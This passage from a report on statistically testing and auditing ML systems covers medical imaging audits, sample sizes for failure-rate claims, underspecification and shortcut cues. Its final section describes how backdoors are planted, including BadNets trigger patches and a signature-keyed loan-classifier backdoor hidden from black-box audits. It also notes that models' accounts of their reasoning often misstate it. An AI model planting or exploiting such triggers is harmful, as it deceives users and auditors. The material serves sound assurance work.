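In the planned subgroup tests, the researchers compared the sexes, four age groups and nine types of fracture, and found nothing unusual. A radiologist then reviewed all ten of the detector's errors on the 400 hips (nine missed fractures and one false alarm) and noticed that hips with abnormal bone came up too often. The team relabelled the images and found six such hips, with either Paget's disease, which disturbs the structure of bone, or a badly deformed femoral head. The detector had misread three of the six, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall.

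Six hips is a very small sample. If the ten errors had fallen at random among the 400 hips, the chance of three or more landing on these six would be about one in 4,600, so the pattern is unlikely to be luck. But the radiologist could have noticed many other patterns, which makes a coincidence more likely than that. Liu and colleagues treat such findings as leads that testers should confirm in a larger sample. At the same frequency, a tester would have to search about 4,000 hips to find sixty with abnormal bone.

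The detector also missed one badly displaced fracture that a doctor would have easily seen. The subgroup tests could not have revealed this, because the AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures, and a fracture can score higher than every healthy hip yet still fall below the detection threshold. In the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022), Oakden-Rayner said that the risks "were only detected via audit".

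If a larger test confirmed the problem, the developers could exclude hips with abnormal bone from the intended use. Someone would then have to recognise the abnormality before the detector reads the image.

### Why testers should be independent

The people who audited the hip detector had also helped to build it. Oakden-Rayner, who defined the fracture types for the subgroup tests, co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the model. The team published unflattering results anyway, but a safety case shouldn't have to rely on auditors being willing to report flaws in their own work.

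Even honest developers can weaken a test. If they see the results, adjust the model and test again on the same cases, they gradually fit the model to the test. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy requires test data to be separate from training data, but this doesn't stop developers from reusing one test set. Testing also involves many small decisions, such as whether a blurred image belongs to the domain or whether an ambiguous output counts as a miss. A developer who hopes for a good result may settle most of them in the system's favour without noticing.

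Independent testers can also put competing products through the same test. In *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software*, Hall (2026) reports that the sensitivity of seven manufacturers' software for finding lung cancer on chest X-rays ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. A hospital could not reliably compare the products this way if each had been tested on a different collection of images.

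Outside auditors know less about the system, but Liu and colleagues think they can get most of the benefit of full access by submitting new cases and receiving the outputs. Liu and colleagues give low priority to obtaining the training data, but want developers to describe it so that auditors know which groups of patients are rare in it. They recommend that users and developers carry out the audit jointly. A sensible division would be for developers to help list the hazards, while independent experts choose the cases, set the correct answers and keep both secret.

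### What later audits have added

The hip detector dates from 2017 and its accuracy is a poor guide to current products, but newer tools also have trouble with unusual bones. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested one on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones brittle. A majority of the radiologists disagreed with the tool in 86 instances. The majority was right in 76 of these, including 52 fractures that the tool had missed. A majority of several readers is more reliable than any one of them, so this does not show that a single radiologist would beat the tool. It is still a reason to include bone disease in the hazard list for any fracture detector.

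Fracture detection tools also perform worse when an image contains more than one fracture. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head* reports AUCs of 0.77 to 0.85 for three commercial products across all fractures, but 0.64 to 0.73 for multiple fractures.

*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) compares a model's performance at two sites. The AUC differed by only 3%, but sensitivity differed by more than 14%, and the model did worse at the site that had supplied more of its training images. Testers should therefore check sensitivity and specificity at the actual threshold for every site rather than infer them from the AUC.

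Audits have also become much larger. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial tool at five British hospital sites for a year without letting it affect patients. The tool sorted 63,083 chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, and experts reviewed cases where it disagreed with the radiologist's report. The experts set aside 412 disagreements caused by errors in the software that extracted labels from the reports, and found 31 clinically significant misses.

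Storey and colleagues give the rate of significant misses as 0.05% of all X-rays. However, a hospital would use the tool to put the X-rays it classified as normal at the back of the queue. There were 12,422 of these, and 31 were significant misses, or about one in 400.

*Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) extends error analysis from a few striking cases to a whole patient population, using statistical models to identify the features of a scan most strongly associated with a missed clot. Other researchers look for weaknesses that no one has labelled by using software to group similar images and search for groups with many errors. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that this can reveal performance gaps in medical imaging models, and *A multimodal slice discovery framework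 for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) proposes a similar search for chest X-rays. With such a tool, the radiologist in the hip audit might have received a group of odd-looking hips instead of having to spot the pattern. An expert would still have to recognise Paget's disease and judge whether the group matters.

General-purpose models fail in new ways that a hazard list from 2022 would probably have left out. According to *ClinEdge*, the most dangerous image failures occurred when a model found one abnormality, reported it confidently and stopped looking for others. People often make the same mistake, but Liu and colleagues wrote that AI was not susceptible to it. Models also followed a patient's written history when it contradicted the image. Testers should include images with two findings and cases with a misleading history.

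### When the experts disagree

A reference standard based on expert opinion depends on which experts are chosen. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026) had five to seven experts read each of 604 recordings of brain activity, looking for a prolonged seizure that needs urgent treatment. A common standard in this field is agreement between two of three experts. Under that standard, the number of recordings counted as positive ranged from 4 to 18, depending on which three experts formed the panel.

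A majority of the group identified eight seizure cases. Individual experts found between 12.5% and 100% of them, and the software found seven. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software. At least 80% of the experts agreed on 582 of the 604 recordings, but only two of those 582 were positive. The experts mostly agreed on who was not having a seizure, so the software's measured sensitivity depends heavily on which experts are on the panel.

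Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, show why disagreement can make a weak system look like an expert. Suppose that the reference standard is a majority vote and that a share $p$ of experts choose the majority answer. Another expert with similar training will then also choose it with probability $p$, so

$$E[\text{accuracy}] = p$$

If experts split three to two, $p$ is 0.6. A further expert will match the standard on about 60% of such cases, and someone tossing a coin will match it on 50%. The chance that the expert matches it on 80 or more of 100 such cases is less than two in 100,000.

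Elangovan and colleagues checked this on 500 chest X-rales labelled by five radiologists. Three other radiologists matched those labels 95% of the time when the five had been unanimous or nearly so, and 63% of the time when they had split three to two. For detecting medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the radiologists scored 0.98 on the clear cases, on a scale that penalises both misses and false alarms, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 scored more than 0.22 lower. On the three-to-two cases, the radiologists fell to 0.72 and the models averaged about 0.76. A tester who pooled all the cases would have seen a much smaller gap than on the clear cases alone.

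Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. This seems better than discarding disputed cases, because readers can see how well the system performs when the answer is clear and how much of the domain has no clear answer.

A reader and an AI can both be wrong even when they agree, as *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) warns. The risk is greater if the model learned from labels made by people with the same training as the testers. Reviewing only the disagreements, as Storey and colleagues did, cannot reveal these shared errors. Testers can look for some of them by checking a random sample of the agreed cases against later scans or surgical results, but some defects will remain hidden from any test of this kind.

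### Paying for expert judgement

The time that experts can spare often limits the size of a test. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues stopped at 400 hips because they did not think busy clinicians would read more. For *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, a London hospital trust ran a tool for finding lung clots on 5,042 scans. Because of staff shortages and a lack of funding, radiologists reviewed only 200 of them, including all 93 that the tool had flagged and 107 that it had not. To calculate results for the whole collection, the researchers assumed that the other 4,842 scans contained no clots, so any clot that the tool missed in those scans counted as a correct answer.

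In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) collected 103,592 readings of chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees, who spent an average of 6.9 minutes on each. At that speed, three independent readings of 1,000 X-rays would take 345 hours, or almost nine working weeks for one person. At $200 an hour, the readings would cost $69,000, not including the cost of collecting the images or settling disagreements between readers. A simple yes or no would take less time, because the *CheXthought* readers had to explain their reasoning aloud and trace where they were looking. CT scans can take more time, since each contains many images. For *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, six radiologists each went through every slice of 229 scans, for a total of 1,374 complete readings.

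Even fewer people can both interpret the images and audit the software. Liu and colleagues note that standard medical training does not teach this combination of skills, and that the UK and Australia lack suitably trained clinicians.

Testers can save some of this time by using evidence that already exists. In the hip audit, surgical records confirmed 585 fractures without another radiologist having to read an X-ray. Such records are less helpful for patients sent home, since a missed fracture appears in them only if the patient comes back.

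## How many tests a safety claim needs

To claim with 95% confidence that a system fails dangerously in fewer than one in 100 cases, testers have to run it on 299 independent random cases from its operating domain without a dangerous failure. For a rate below one in 1,000, they need 2,995 cases. These numbers apply to any black box, with or without machine learning. The number of cases required and the price of expert judgement determine which safety claims testers can afford to test.

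### Tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails on a share $p$ of cases. Its chance of passing one test is $1-p$, so its chance of passing $n$ independent tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. A system that fails once in 100 cases has an even chance of passing 69 tests in a row, so 69 clean results are weak evidence that it does better than that. Testers need so many tests that a system with failure rate $p$ would pass them all with a probability of at most $\alpha$:

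$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The confidence is $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $p = 0.01$, the formula gives 299 tests. For small failure rates at 95% confidence, $n$ is roughly $3/p$. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.99% only about triples the number of tests, from 299 to 917, but a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests at any confidence level. Three expert readings of an X-ray came to about $69 earlier in this report. At that price, labelling the cases would cost about $21,000 for a claimed failure rate of one in 100, $207,000 for one in 1,000 and over $20 million for one in 100,000.

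The 95% means that a system with failure rate $p$ or worse has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that a system that passed has a failure rate below $p$ is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the testers knew about the system beforehand.

For a machine that runs continuously, such as a cobot, testers count hours instead of cases. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. To show a rate below one per 100,000 hours, testers need about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years on one machine. A hundred identical machines could finish in about 125 days of nonstop work, as long as they don't all meet the same situations.

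The assumption that tests are independent is easy to violate. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 299 pictures in about ten seconds, but they are so similar that they amount to little more than one test. Ten X-rays of one patient also provide less evidence than ten X-rays of different patients. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results in which small departures from independence significantly affected the claims an assessor could make. It is safer to count patients or separate picking jobs than images.

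### When the system fails a test

One failure doesn't rule out the claim, but it makes the claim more expensive. If testers allow up to $r$ failures, they need enough tests that a system with failure rate $p$ would rarely have so few:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{r} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k} \le \alpha$$

The table gives the resulting number of tests at 95% confidence.

| Dangerous failures allowed | Tests for a rate below 1 in 100 | Tests for a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
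|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

Testers have to choose how many tests to run and how many failures to allow before they start. Suppose they plan 299 tests with no failures allowed, see one failure, and then decide to continue to 473 tests and accept the system if it doesn't fail again. A system with a 1% failure rate now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

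Developers may prefer to repair the fault and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is stricter to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. In their example, the software must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly, and the assessor initially treats every failure rate as equally likely. This takes 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 in total after one failure. Starting again takes at most 9,204 in total, when the failure comes on the last demand of the first run, and usually far fewer. With a learned component, the repair is usually more training, which can also change answers that used to be right.

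The testers also need to record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Their invented log contains 50,000 decisions, including two missed dangers and two needless interventions. If the log had recorded only "four failures", nobody could tell how many were missed dangers. They found that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors use it cautiously.

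A claim about misses has to be tested on enough patients who have the condition, because a tool can't miss it in anyone else. If a quarter of the wrists in a department are fractured, testers need about 1,200 random wrists to get 299 fractures. For a disease that affects one patient in 200, they would need about 60,000 patients to get 299 cases. The brain recordings that Alsherbini and colleagues studied included only eight seizure cases by majority vote. Even software that found all eight could, at 95% confidence, be missing up to 31% of seizures.

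### Drawing cases in the right proportions

A bigger sample doesn't help if its proportions are wrong. Wiesbrock's two testers reported accuracies of 94% and 86% for a pet classifier with a true accuracy of 90.7%, because one had collected mostly cats and the other mostly dogs. With a million pictures in the same proportions, the first tester would still have measured 94%, but with a smaller margin of error.

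Wiesbrock notes that the testers could have corrected their results by weighting cats and dogs according to their real frequencies. But weighting makes the result less precise. The first tester had only 100 dogs, and dogs make up three sevenths of the real population, so the weighted result depends heavily on those few pictures. Although the tester labelled 1,000 pictures, the result is about as precise as one from 335 random pictures. Weighting also corrects only for features that someone has labelled, and it can't make up for a kind of case that is missing from the test set.

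The alternative is to draw cases in the right proportions from the start, either from real operation or from Wiesbrock's probability model of the domain. To build the model, experts list everything that can occur and its properties, then divide each property into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate or strong wind. Each combination of classes is an abstract test case, and the model assigns it a probability. For example, if three sevenths of the pictures show dogs and a third of the dogs are black, a black dog has a probability of one seventh. A common method in ordinary software testing covers every combination about equally often, which would give rare combinations far too much weight.

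Software then draws combinations according to their probabilities and turns each into a concrete scene by choosing exact values. For example, a "fast" vehicle, defined as travelling at 50 to 150 km/h, might be given a speed of 87 km/h. A simulator can render the scene for the system under test.

Experts have to decide how finely to divide the domain. Wiesbrock advises them to keep splitting each class until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout it. He concedes that nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources, but argues that any approximation is better than none. An approximation is less reassuring when the safety claim is strict. Suppose a system always fails in dense fog, which occurs in one case in 1,000, but the experts estimate that it occurs in one in 10,000. The model then understates the failure rate by 0.0009, which is nearly the whole allowance if the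 target is one in 1,000.

Wiesbrock also gives two rules for when testers may stop. Under the simpler rule, they run enough tests to know the failure rate to within a margin $d$, which takes

$$n \ge \left(\frac{z}{d}\right)^2 \hat p$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed failure rate and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The system passes if $\hat p$ is below the permitted rate $p_0$ by more than the margin. If the permitted rate is 1%, the observed rate 0.5% and the margin 0.4 percentage points, the evaluation requires 1,201 tests.

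The other rule limits both the chance of rejecting a good system and the chance of accepting a bad one. The developers expect a true failure rate $p$ of about half the permitted rate, and the number of tests is

$$n \ge \left(\frac{z_\alpha\, s + z_\beta\, s_0}{p_0 - p}\right)^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance of rejecting the good system, $\beta$ is the chance of accepting the bad one, and each $z$ is the matching value from the normal distribution (1.645 for 5%). The standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result is $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for the good system and $s_0 = \sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$ for the bad one. With both chances at 5%, a permitted rate of 1% and an expected rate of 0.5%, testers need about 3,130 tests. That is ten times as many as under the zero-failure rule, which saves tests by ignoring the first kind of mistake. A system that fails once in 200 cases is twice as good as it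 has to be, yet it has only a 22% chance of passing 299 tests without a failure. Developers who choose the cheap test therefore need a system far better than the one they promise.

A railway research project has tried the domain model on an exploratory basis. Wiesbrock says the next step is to test it in depth on a specific AI system and compare it with conventional methods.

### Setting the pass mark and protecting the test set

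The formulas require choosing a maximum failure rate, which Nessler and colleagues insist should come from the risk analysis. They write that risk managers in ordinary engineering treat the likelihood of a failure as a given, but that developers of a learned model should instead set a target likelihood based on the tolerable risk and then meet it.

For example, the invented wrist tool reads 1,836 examinations a year. Suppose a quarter of them, 459, show a fracture. The hospital allows at most one fracture in two years to be missed by both the tool and the radiologist, who reads every examination within 24 hours. If the radiologist catches nine in ten of the tool's misses, the tool may miss five fractures a year, or about 1.1%. Testing against a 1% pass mark requires 299 fractures, which the department sees in about eight months. Without the radiologist, the tool could miss only one fracture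 in two years, or about 0.1%, and the test would require 2,995 fractures, or six and a half years of cases.

Nessler and colleagues also want a fresh random sample for every test. No information about the test cases may reach the training process, either through the data or through what the engineers know, so the testers should draw the sample after training ends. This rules out a fixed test set for certification. Researchers can use a fixed public benchmark to compare algorithms, but when a company's sales depend on the result, nobody can exclude a leak of information about the test set into training.

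Nessler and colleagues would let developers construct the training set however they like, even with artificial examples or deliberately distorted proportions. Wiesbrock disagrees and wants training data, as well as test data, to be statistically balanced. Balanced training data may well be good engineering, but for assurance Nessler and colleagues have the better argument, because testers can measure the failure rate on a representative test set, whereas training on representative data doesn't guarantee that the rate is low.

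As exceptions to purely random testing, they allow testers to use some synthetic cases, or to sample critical situations more heavily and adjust the results, if the testers can justify this mathematically for their application. They still consider a large number of independent samples unavoidable for many applications.

Their criticism of the 2023 draft of the EU AI Act follows from these rules. They complained that it required a huge volume of documentation but set no testable level of quality and never mentioned random selection of test data. Much of this criticism still applies to the Act adopted in 2024. Article 10 requires "sufficiently representative" data sets for high-risk systems without mentioning random sampling. Article 9 requires developers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define in advance, so they must have a pass mark, but the Act doesn't specify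 what it should be or how to draw the test cases.

### What narrowing the domain changes

The size of the operating domain appears nowhere in these formulas. Testers need 299 clean tests to show a failure rate below one in 100, whether the system is a cobot in one factory cell or a car that drives on every road in Europe. Restricting deployment therefore doesn't reduce the number of tests for a given failure rate. (It may well make the system fail less often, but that is a separate benefit.)

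The main statistical benefit of restricted deployment is that testers can draw a random sample. An engineer can record every part that reaches a factory cell over several months and pick 299 of the recordings at random. A hospital can do the same with last year's X-rays. Nobody has a list of all the situations on European roads to sample from, and a convenient collection of road videos can misrepresent how often each situation occurs without anyone noticing.

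A narrow domain also contains fewer subgroups. An average can hide a group for which the system is unsafe. Wiesbrock shows this with a train system that may miss at most one person in 100 million. Suppose it misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly the permitted rate, although the system misses dark-skinned people at twice that rate. The testers therefore need a separate bound for each group, and each bound requires a full set of tests.

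The number of these sets grows quickly with the number of attributes. Suppose a domain has eight attributes, such as lighting, camera and type of part, with four possible values each. That gives $4^8$, or 65,536, combinations. At 299 tests each, bounds for all of them would take about 19.6 million tests. If the engineers fix five of the attributes, 64 combinations remain, which take 19,136 tests. Both totals are too low for 95% confidence in all the bounds at once, because each bound has its own 5% chance of being wrong. That confidence would take 712 tests for each of the 64 combinations, or about 46,000 in total, and about 92 million for the full domain.

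Few applications need a bound for every combination. Experts can decide which groups matter, such as those where a mistake would do more harm or where they suspect a weakness. They may also have to search for cases, since a random sample would need about three million cases to include 299 of a combination that occurs once in 10,000. Testers can collect these cases deliberately, as long as they choose at random within the group and weight the group correctly in the overall result.

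Narrowing the deployment can also reduce the harm each failure does, which makes a higher failure rate tolerable. If a radiologist reviews every wrist, for example, the test needs 299 fractures instead of 2,995. Similarly, a cobot that moves slowly and grips gently can be allowed to misjudge a part's position more often than one that swings a heavy casting. Narrowing reduces the basic number of tests only when it lowers harm in this way, because testers then have to support a weaker claim.

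### The limits found in 1993

Two 1993 papers applied this arithmetic to the most critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for 10 billion hours before failing. Testers with one copy would expect to wait over a million years for a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would expect to wait 114 years.

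Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of avoiding such tests. The first is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They tried this with data from an experiment in which researchers had removed faults from six programs. For one program, finding only the last fault that had to be removed would have taken about 340,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two neural networks trained on the same images would probably share many mistakes too.

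They found one exception, which is that testing is feasible if a system rarely receives inputs in use and testers can run them quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that gets one input an hour would still need almost 32 years of testing, but a system that gets one a month would need only 16 days. They set this exception aside because real-time systems seldom get inputs so infrequently, and because checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Medical image-reading tools come closer to the exception, since one clinic may send only a few dozen images a day. But an expert has to supply the right answer for each test image, so testing is limited by the expert's time instead of computing time.

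Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer had no earlier knowledge and the system has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one is only one half. An even chance of surviving a billion hours requires first observing a billion hours without a failure.

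Experience with other products adds only limited evidence. If a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable products in ten attempts, an observer with no other information should put the probability that the next one will also be sufficiently reliable at 11/12, or about 92%. That is far below the near-certainty required for an aircraft. The estimate also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no convincing measure of similarity.

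One remedy they discuss is to design the surroundings so that safety depends less on the software. They cite British guidelines for nuclear power, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes 29,956 tests without a failure, which is feasible but expensive. This is essentially the argument for restricted deployment, made long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

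In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier work and found its basic message still valid. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but this shifted the doubt to matters such as whether the test equipment works and whether the program that marks the answers is right. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, yet also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

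### Whether earlier evidence can replace tests

The 1993 results are most discouraging for an observer who starts with no knowledge, but real assessors usually have some, perhaps from records at another site or analyses of the design. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. A prior chosen for convenience can make the assessor more confident than the evidence justifies.

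Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for limiting this danger. The assessor states only the few probabilities that the evidence supports. Many priors fit these probabilities, and the method uses the one that gives the safety claim the least support. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) is an early paper on the method.

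In a simple case, the assessor says only that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $\theta$. The claim to support is that the rate is at most $p$, which is larger than $\varepsilon$. The least favourable prior assumes that a good system is only just good, with a rate of exactly $\varepsilon$, and that a bad system is only just bad, with a rate slightly above $p$, because such a system is the hardest to expose. After $n$ tests without a failure, the confidence in the claim is then at least

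$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Suppose the claim is one in 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the system meets the stricter figure reaches 95% confidence after 830 tests, compared with 2,995 under the ordinary rule. One who starts out 50% sure needs 3,270 tests, and one who starts out 10% sure needs 5,710, so earlier evidence saves tests here only if it is strong. The comparison with the ordinary rule is rough because the two kinds of confidence don't mean quite the same thing.

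Salako and Muhammad show that weak evidence can greatly increase the number of tests needed. In their example with 46 future demands, an assessor with a complete prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities of three broad ranges from that prior, the number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. The complete prior added a lot of information that the assessor may not have been able to justify.

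Failures are also more damaging under this method. In the simple case above, a single failure reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, however many tests the system passes. The least favourable prior is then one in which a good system never fails, so the failure proves that this system is not a good one. To remedy this, Salako and Muhammad require evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect. The imperfection is easy to argue for a learned component, since hardly anyone expects one to be perfect. If the assessor who was 90% sure can also rule out any failure rate below one in 100,000, one failure raises the requirement from 830 tests to about 5,400.

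Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, accept that testing self-driving cars on the road alone would take an infeasible number of miles. But they argue that earlier knowledge could help substantially if the car's design justifies strong expectations of safety. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise suggests that an assessor who is already relatively confident could reduce the testing to a feasible amount.

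The 1993 objection still applies to the strictest claims. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe before testing that the system will run that long without failing. A developer who claims one failure in 1,000 cases can get useful support from another hospital's records if the patients and equipment are similar. It is hard to see what record could justify the initial belief needed to claim one failure in a billion hours.

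Assessors can also build confidence in stages. In what Salako and Muhammad describe as "confidence bootstrapping", the operator first deploys a few self-driving cars for a limited time, so that the total risk stays small even if the cars are worse than expected. Each period without a failure then supports a claim about a longer period or a larger fleet.

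## What black-box tests can miss

Passing 2,995 random cases without a failure is evidence of how often a system fails, but it doesn't show how the system reaches its answers. Two systems can pass the same test for different reasons, and those reasons matter when the cases change or someone tries to make the system fail.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need access to more than a system's inputs and outputs. A system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones are relevant, and they often miss failures that typical test sets don't contain. Auditors also can't study components separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they don't know whether the model or a filter refused it, or what would happen if the filter broke. When auditors try to explain an output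 from outside the system, they often misidentify its cause, and a language model's own account of its reasoning tends not to match what it computed. Finally, a list of failures gives developers little help with repairs beyond letting them train the model on the failed cases, which may leave the underlying problem in place.

Casper and colleagues write mainly about general-purpose systems. They say that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box "without additional assumptions". Restricted deployment adds the assumption that the cases in use will resemble a random sample from the stated domain. Under that assumption, testers can generalise from tested to untested cases, at least for the failure rate. The problem with components is also smaller in a factory cell, where engineers install the sensors and stops themselves and can test each one. But the assumption can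 be false, and it doesn't help with explanations or repairs.

### Equal scores, different models

Training usually involves random numbers, so two runs of the same process on the same data produce different models. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They trained ten models on retinal photographs, changing only the random seed. The models performed about equally well on photographs from familiar types of camera, but their results varied much more on photographs from a type not used in training. A tester who had only photographs from the familiar types could not have known which model would perform best on the new type.

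*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes a similar result for models that answer medical questions about images. Models with similar scores behaved very differently once the researchers removed the images, so the scores did not show how much each model relied on the images.

A narrow domain removes most of this problem. The ten retinal models are nearly interchangeable for a clinic that uses only the familiar cameras, and a rule that rejects images from other cameras prevents the models from being used outside that domain. The models may still differ on a small group of patients within the domain, which is one reason to test important groups separately.

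A test result also applies only to the trained model that was tested. If the developer retrains the model with a new random seed, the new version may fail on different cases. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that this variation increases the evidence needed to claim that one medical imaging model is better than another.

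### Answers that depend on an irrelevant cue

The collapsed-lung detector described earlier did much better on patients with a chest drain, who had already been treated. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a radiologist reviewing the detector's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains and found that 80% of the collapsed-lung cases had one. When the detector reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time in patients with drains and 60% of the time in those without.

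The radiologist needed only the images and the model's outputs. This counts against the strongest reading of Casper and colleagues' argument, because it shows that a domain expert can sometimes find a hidden cue without examining the model's internals.

Testers can also search for cues more systematically by covering parts of an image. A detector that still finds lung disease with the lungs covered must be using something other than the lungs. *Mask of Truth* reports strong evidence of such cues in chest X-ray models, but the same analysis of scores showed no sign of them in glaucoma detection, where they may be harder to see. *RoentMod* instead makes synthetic changes to chest X-rays to expose a model's shortcuts. Dividing the results by recorded attributes such as age or sex is less useful here. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*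 (2026) points out that this can't expose failures caused by image characteristics that nobody recorded.

The harm a cue does depends on the domain. Suppose a detector finds 95% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 60% of those without. It finds 88% in a hospital-wide sample where 80% have drains, but only 60% in an emergency department that sees patients before treatment. If the developers had written "patients not yet treated" into the intended use, a random sample from that domain would have shown the 60% figure, even if nobody had thought about drains.

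A cue that holds throughout the domain does no harm there. For example, a cobot's vision system might recognise a part by the blue tray it arrives in. As long as every such part comes in a blue tray and nothing else does, the system will pick correctly, and tests in the cell will measure its failure rate accurately. If the supplier changes the trays, the system may no longer recognise the part. Tray colour was always an attribute of the domain, but the engineers had no reason to list it because they didn't know the system depended on it.

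A cue that fails only occasionally is harder to notice. If one part in 1,000 arrives in the wrong tray, a test of 299 random parts has only a 26% chance of including one. The claim about the overall failure rate can still be true, because the cue causes at most one failure per 1,000 parts. However, those failures may be the dangerous ones. In the X-ray example, they would occur mostly among untreated patients, for whom a collapsed lung can be life-threatening.

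### Faults planted on purpose

A backdoor is a fault that someone builds into a model so that it misbehaves only when the input contains a secret trigger. According to *DeBackdoor* (2025), the first backdoor attack was BadNets, which used a patch on the image as the trigger. The attacker adds the patch to some training images, changes their labels to the answer the attacker wants and trains the model as usual. The model learns that the patch is a strong sign of that answer, but classifies images without the patch normally. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern in an industrial fault-detection model, which scored high on clean data and low on data with the trigger.

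More random tests don't help find the trigger. Suppose the model fails when 32 bits of an image, each too minor for anyone to see, match one particular pattern. An ordinary image would match it by accident about once in 4.3 billion cases. The model's failure rate is as low as the tests suggest until an attacker who knows the pattern starts inserting it, and the attacker can then make the model fail as often as they choose.

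*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an untrusted developer can hide a backdoor from any black-box test. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier, and the company builds in a check for a digital signature like those that secure online payments. Anyone with the secret key can get a loan approved by altering the last few bits of the requested amount. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find any input on which the altered model differs from the original, even for an auditor who can query both.

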